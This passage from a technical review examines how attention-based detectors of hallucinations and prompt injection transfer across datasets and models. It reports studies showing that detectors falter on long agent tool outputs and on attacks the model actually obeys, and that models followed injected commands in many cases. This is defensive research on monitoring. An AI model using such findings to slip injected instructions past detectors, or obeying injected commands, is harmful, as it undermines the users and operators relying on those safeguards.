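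They also chose heads for Mistral-7B on each of five datasets and tested every choice on all five. On the two summarisation datasets, XSum and RAGTruth's news summaries, heads chosen on a different dataset scored within one standard deviation of TOHA's usual result. For the other three datasets they claim only that TOHA remained competitive with other methods, so its scores could still have dropped considerably. Those scores also have the furthest to fall, since TOHA reaches 0.76 to 0.96 on these three datasets when the heads are chosen and tested on the same one.

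The evidence for summarisation is also weaker than it looks. Bazarova and colleagues ran t-tests on five runs per condition and found no significant differences. If borrowed heads vary between runs as much as TOHA's own, these tests can reliably detect only falls of at least about 0.10 on XSum and 0.18 on the news summaries. TOHA scores 0.60 on the news summaries with its own heads, so even a fall to chance would have been significant only about one time in three. The lowest p-value, 0.134 for CoQA heads on XSum, corresponds to a difference of about 0.05.

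Hung and colleagues make the stronger claim that a head that attends less to the instruction during an attack in one dataset will do the same in another, so Attention Tracker needs only 30 synthetic sentences and their attacked versions to find the heads for any dataset. They found that largely the same heads in Qwen2-1.5B reacted most on the synthetic sentences and on two public collections.

The detector's scores on those collections support the claim. With heads chosen on synthetic sentences, it scored at least 0.97 on deepset and 0.99 on Open-Prompt-Injection in all five models. Open-Prompt-Injection covers five tasks and four styles of attack, only some of which resemble the command in the synthetic sentences. However, neither collection contains the long tool outputs that an AI agent has to read.

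### Six sources and one reader

Volodichev and colleagues ran the broadest transfer test of hallucination detectors on HaluBench, which draws on RAGTruth, FinanceBench, DROP, HaluEval and two medical sources, CovidQA and PubMedQA. They first filtered the collection, because a classifier using only the words of the answer had reached an AUROC of 0.84 on the unfiltered version. They then gave Qwen3-8B each context, question and existing answer.

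Each detector except RAUQ, which needed no labels, used about 150 labels per source to choose one setting. The setting was the number of copying heads for INTRYGUE, the layer for LLM-Check, and the set of heads for TOHA. The researchers also built a variant of Lookback Lens that averages at most ten chosen heads instead of training a probe on all of them. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six test sources.

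| Detector | Setting chosen on the test source | On one other source | On the other five together | On all six together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAUQ | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| INTRYGUE | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| INTRYGUE's sink rate alone | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| LLM-Check | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| TOHA | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Lookback Lens, at most ten heads | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

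All these scores come from held-out examples, so the drop from the first column to the second reflects only transfer loss. The Lookback Lens variant lost 0.15. It was among the best detectors with heads chosen on the test source, but did no better than chance with heads chosen on another source.

Detectors with fewer options generally lost less. RAUQ's loss is zero by construction, and INTRYGUE only chooses how many heads to take from a ranking that ignores the labels. But the sink rate alone involves the same choice and lost 0.04. On RAGTruth, it scored 0.80 with the number of heads chosen on RAGTruth and 0.51 with the number chosen on CovidQA, whereas the full INTRYGUE score was 0.89 both times. INTRYGUE's insensitivity to the number of heads therefore seems to come largely from the entropy it multiplies by the sink rate, as the flat curves in the earlier experiments suggested.

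Choosing the setting on several sources together helped the sink rate but did little for the detectors that choose heads or a layer. Volodichev and colleagues explain that each detector still has to use a single setting for every source. Pooling can also distort the ranking of heads. If hallucinations are more common in some sources than others, a head that only distinguishes the sources will look useful on the pooled labels. A designer can avoid this by computing each head's AUROC within each source and averaging the results.

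A trained probe can use labels from several sources more flexibly. In a separate experiment with the same reader, Volodichev and colleagues trained and tested probes on all of HaluBench. A probe on attention-sink statistics from every head reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for a probe on seven simpler statistics pooled over selected heads. Because the AUROC covers all the sources at once, the first probe may owe some of its score to telling them apart.

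The small test sets limit what we can conclude from the transfer results. Each source has only 138 to 166 test examples, so a typical AUROC is uncertain by 0.09 in either direction. The averages are less uncertain, but still too uncertain to tell whether TOHA really loses more than LLM-Check. The Lookback Lens loss is too large to be due to the small test sets alone, although the researchers chose its heads only once per source.

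TOHA averaged only 0.61 even with heads chosen on the test source, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Its inventors designed it for a model reading its own answers, but Qwen3-8B did not write the answers used here. Three of the researchers, Andrei Volodichev, Dmitry Simakov and Alexey Zaytsev, also co-wrote the TOHA paper, and Volodichev co-wrote *INTRYGUE*. Their stake in these detectors is more reason for caution about INTRYGUE's good result than about TOHA's poor one.

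### Noise, missing signal and reversed signal

A detector may fail on a new source because the selection mostly fit noise, because the signal is missing there, or because the signal has the opposite sign there. More labels from the original source help only with the first problem.

The earlier pool of 1,024 uncorrelated heads, 20 of them useful, shows the difference. Suppose only ten of the useful heads are also useful on a second source, and the other ten carry either no signal there or an equally strong signal in the opposite direction. The designer keeps the top 20 heads.

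| Labels from the original source | Original source | New source, ten heads without signal | New source, ten heads reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

If some heads lose their signal on the new source, more labels improve the detector on both sources, but the transfer loss grows from 0.10 to 0.17. A small transfer loss can therefore mean that the detector was poor even on the original source. If half the useful heads reverse their signal instead, more labels from the original source don't improve the detector on the new one.

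TOHA's choice of heads on PubMedQA appears to reflect noise. The chosen heads scored 0.50 on new PubMedQA examples, 0.39 on RAGTruth and 0.43 on HaluEval. Even if all of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads were useless, the best would reach about 0.66 by luck on 150 balanced labels, so the selection could have looked successful on those labels. The average transfer loss, as usually defined, is only 0.01 because the heads did poorly on PubMedQA too. For someone checking HaluEval answers, the more useful comparison is with heads chosen on HaluEval, which scored 0.81.

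TOHA seems to select the same heads repeatedly when the selection set contains a clear signal. Heads chosen on RAGTruth, CovidQA and HaluEval gave almost identical results on every test source, so the three selections were probably the same or nearly so, which supports Bazarova and colleagues' observation about recurring heads. But these heads scored 0.44 on PubMedQA and 0.46 on FinanceBench, so heads that recur across several datasets may still fail on a new one.

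FinanceBench seems to lack the signal that these detectors use, so picking better heads or neurons is unlikely to help there, though a different statistic might.

In the Lookback Lens variant, heads chosen on CovidQA scored 0.65 on new CovidQA examples but 0.31 on RAGTruth, which is much too low to be chance variation around 0.5. These heads rank RAGTruth answers the wrong way round, and more CovidQA labels would only make the designer more confident in them.

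INTRYGUE scored between 0.38 and 0.41 on DROP regardless of the source used to choose k, including DROP itself. These figures all come from the same DROP test examples, so they are not independent evidence of a reversal. If the reversal is real, it may come from the entropy rather than the heads, since the sink rate alone scored 0.54 to 0.56. RAUQ reached 0.66 on DROP, so the reader provides some usable signal.

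A few labels from the new source can show that a score's direction has reversed, even when they are too few to choose new heads. If INTRYGUE's true AUROC on DROP is 0.40, 50 balanced labels would give an AUROC below 0.5 about nine times in ten. The designer could then reverse the score and expect an AUROC of about 0.60. Choosing between two directions is far less likely to overfit than choosing again from a thousand heads.

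### Prompt injection in longer inputs

Kawasaki and Lee tested Attention Tracker's claim on agents. They used the same synthetic sentences and five models as Hung and colleagues, and added three collections of attacks. They also chose heads using each public collection and tested them on the others. Each cell gives Attention Tracker's AUROC and then AttnDA's, averaged over the five models.

| Training data | deepset | LLMail-Inject | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
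|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.89 / 0.84 | 0.72 / 0.83 | 0.57 / 0.62 |
| deepset | 0.98 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.82 / 0.86 | 0.55 / 0.65 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.93 / 0.89 | 0.73 / 0.82 | 0.53 / 0.62 |
| InjecAgent | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.73 / 0.79 | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.62 / 0.65 |
| AgentDojo | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.82 / 0.81 | 0.73 / 0.82 | 0.62 / 0.94 |

With heads chosen on synthetic sentences, Attention Tracker worked well on deepset and fairly well on LLMail-Inject, but it was near chance on AgentDojo for four of the five models. Its AgentDojo scores were 0.39 for Qwen2-1.5B, 0.50 for Phi-3-mini, 0.53 for Llama3-8B, 0.59 for Mistral-7B and 0.83 for Gemma-2-9B. With only 51 AgentDojo examples, each score could be off by about 0.15, so only Gemma's is clearly different from chance.

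AgentDojo inputs are much longer than deepset's because they include the output of software tools. In Llama3-8B, the attention scores of normal and attacked inputs largely overlapped on AgentDojo, whereas normal inputs scored visibly higher on deepset.

Attention Tracker did little better on AgentDojo when its heads were chosen on that dataset (0.62), so poor selection data cannot fully explain its failure. Its rule also excludes the many heads that react in the opposite direction on AgentDojo. AttnDA can use those heads, but it reached at most 0.65 on AgentDojo when trained on other data.

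Kawasaki and Lee also checked whether small samples could explain the differences in AttnDA's weights between collections. For Qwen2-1.5B, they drew bootstrap samples of each training set, fitted weights to each sample, and compared the weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for weights in the same proportions and 0 for unrelated ones. Weights fitted to two samples of AgentDojo had an average similarity of 0.80, with most values between 0.54 and 0.94. Weights from AgentDojo and any other collection had an average similarity of 0.06 to 0.17. Sampling noise alone would not produce such a large difference. However, the similarity of 0.53 between deepset and InjecAgent is within the range for two samples of InjecAgent.

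Weights fitted on AgentDojo worked on the other collections, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86. On deepset and LLMail-Inject, attention to the instruction falls in nearly all heads during an attack, so very different weightings can detect the attacks as long as heads with negative weights dominate. Weights fitted on those collections fail on AgentDojo because the collections provide almost no information about heads whose attention to the instruction rises. The InjecAgent results are less certain because that collection has only 16 normal examples.

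AttnDA averaged 0.79 and Attention Tracker 0.75 over the 12 pairings of different public collections. A logistic regression on the model's last-layer activations averaged 0.58, although it had reached 0.94 when trained and tested on the same collection. Its inputs contain much more information about wording and topic than attention shares do, and it has more weights to fit, but this extra flexibility helped only when the training data resembled the test data.

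### Attacks that succeed and attacks that fail

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) of the security company Operant AI retested Attention Tracker on two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. For each model, they repeated the head selection on 30 normal and 30 attacked synthetic sentences, then tested the detector on 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs in the same format.

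| Model | All attacks | Attacks the model obeyed | Attacks the model did not obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

The overall score is a weighted average of the other two. Qwen obeyed 40% of the attacks, so its overall AUROC is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.69 = 0.79. The same heads would score about 0.90 on a collection where 80% of the attacks succeeded. The overall score could therefore drop from one collection to another, and look like a transfer loss, simply because the model resists more attacks in the second.

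This result fits the idea behind Attention Tracker, since a model that ignores an injected command should shift its attention less. Hung and colleagues also found that attack types with higher success rates reduced attention to the instruction more. The low score on failed attacks matters only if the operator wants to know about every attempt, rather than just those likely to work.

Differences in wording could explain part of the gap. Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that succeeded and that share similar added text. These versions make up 41% of Gemma's successful attacks but 7% of Qwen's. The gap is about 0.25 for both models, so the added text is probably not the main cause. Successful attacks may still differ from failed ones in length or type.

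PIShield, a probe trained to detect whether an injection is present, showed the opposite pattern. On Qwen it scored 0.64 for successful attacks and 0.90 for failed ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious attack may be easy for the model both to recognise and reject. A designer who ranks components on obvious attacks could therefore choose components that miss more effective attacks.

### Whether longer lists transfer better

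Keeping more heads makes it more likely that some will work on a new source. In the invented pool, ten of the 20 useful heads have no signal on the new source. With 400 labels for selection, the top five heads score 0.79 on the original source and 0.65 on the new one, while the top 20 score 0.94 and 0.77. With a perfect ranking and a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of heads, going from five heads to 20 raises the score on the new source only from 0.61 to 0.62.

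Related tasks seem to share heads. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that takes images and text, on six image-classification datasets. They ranked heads by how much of the variation in each head's output they could reconstruct from the model's internal directions for the class names. They then reversed the sign of the top heads' outputs and measured how far the model's accuracy fell.

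Lists of 16 heads overlapped most between datasets with similar content. The two sets of digit images shared many heads, as did the two sets of aerial and satellite images. Reversing the heads chosen for one dataset also lowered accuracy more on similar datasets than on others. Reversing the heads chosen for digits lowered accuracy on traffic signs, probably because many signs contain numbers. Similar content evidently mattered more than the general look of the images.

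The number of heads reversed mattered for one of the six datasets. Reversing the top 16 heads had little effect on texture recognition, but reversing the top 32 reduced it substantially. Basile and colleagues suggest that more heads serve the same function for textures, so the model can still recognize them without 16 of those heads. Reversing random heads from the same layers had much less effect.

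These experiments measure whether the model needs certain heads to do its task. A detector needs heads whose values differ between faulty and sound examples, and a head can be essential to the task without showing such a difference. The results make it plausible that heads transfer between similar sources, but they don't show how accurate a detector using those heads would be.

In AggTruth, trained probes that used longer lists of heads did not consistently perform better on a new task, perhaps because changes in the correlations between heads offset the benefit of including more of them.

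### Moving to a new model

A designer who changes models could reuse the list of heads, reuse settings such as k, or repeat the whole selection.

It makes no sense to reuse the list on a separately trained model, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping heads 5 and 20 in an ordinary attention module, together with all their weights, would leave the model's outputs unchanged. (In models where groups of heads share some weights, this requires swapping whole groups.) Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, but head 5 in a given layer of one has no particular relation to head 5 in the same layer of the other. Some positions do not exist in smaller models such as Qwen2-1.5B, which has only 28 layers of 12 heads.

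A selection is more likely to carry over to a fine-tuned copy of the original model, because the copy's heads start with the same weights and functions. Bazarova et al., Hung et al., Kawasaki et al. and Gupta et al. all chose heads anew for each model, so their results don't show whether a selection still works after fine-tuning. A designer could test this by comparing the old selection with random heads from the same layers on labelled examples from the fine-tuned model. For hallucination, the test needs new labels if the fine-tuned model writes different answers.

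If the detector uses a fixed model to read the answers, the chosen heads can stay the same when a company replaces the model that writes them. But the detector then has to judge answers from a new model, which may make different kinds of mistakes.

A head's function may carry over to a new model even though its position does not. Bazarova and colleagues found that the heads TOHA often selects in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B tend to be among each model's 25 strongest copying heads. A designer could therefore look for copying heads in a new model. However, in the earlier comparison on CoQA, copying heads were a good substitute for TOHA's chosen heads only in Llama-2-7B.

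Settings also depend on the model. Attention Tracker's default margin of four standard deviations selected about three heads in Llama3-8B, 19 in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 12 in Gemma-4-26B-A4B. If Gupta and Tembey had copied the head count (k = 3) instead of the margin, they would have left out most of the heads that passed in the newer models. The share of heads selected also varies. The smaller selections that Matys and colleagues listed for AggTruth ranged from 10% to 46% of the pool.

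Relative depth is at best a rough guide to where the useful components are. Hung and colleagues found that most of Attention Tracker's heads were in the first few layers or the middle layers in all five models. For PIShield, Gupta and Tembey selected layer 24 of 40 in Qwen (60% of the way through) and layer 20 of 30 in Gemma (67%). For a probe that detects exposure to an injection, they selected layer 18 in Qwen (45%) and layer 10 in Gemma (33%). Copying the relative depth from Qwen to Gemma would have missed the chosen layer by two layers for PIShield and by three or four for the exposure probe, although neighbouring layers may work nearly as well.

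Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also produces ordinary attention weights in only every fourth layer, so a rule that takes one head from each layer would have ten layers to use instead of 40.

Repeating the selection procedure is the safest option, and it can give consistent results within a family of models. Volodichev and colleagues fitted their probe on seven attention statistics separately for four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. All four read the same answers, so differences in the answers could not affect the comparison:

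| Dataset | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth questions | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| HaluBench | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| TRIVIA+ | 0.64 | 0.67 |

A change of dataset made a difference of about 0.2, while a change of model size made a difference of at most about 0.03.

TOHA's results varied more across model families. With heads chosen separately for each of five models, it scored between 0.79 and 0.92 on CoQA and between 0.77 and 0.96 on SQuAD. Each model wrote its own answers, so these ranges reflect both differences between the models and how easy each model's mistakes were to detect.

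The best method can also change with the model. Of the five methods in Gupta and Tembey's test, the exposure probe had the highest overall AUROC on Qwen (0.84) and the lowest on Gemma (0.68). PIShield was the best on Gemma (0.94) but scored 0.79 on Qwen.

Even an unchanged procedure can fail on a new model because models divide text into tokens differently. Attention Tracker has to identify which tokens belong to the instruction, and Kawasaki and Lee found that the original code misplaced the boundaries for some models. Checking the boundaries by hand on a few inputs takes little effort and needs no labels.
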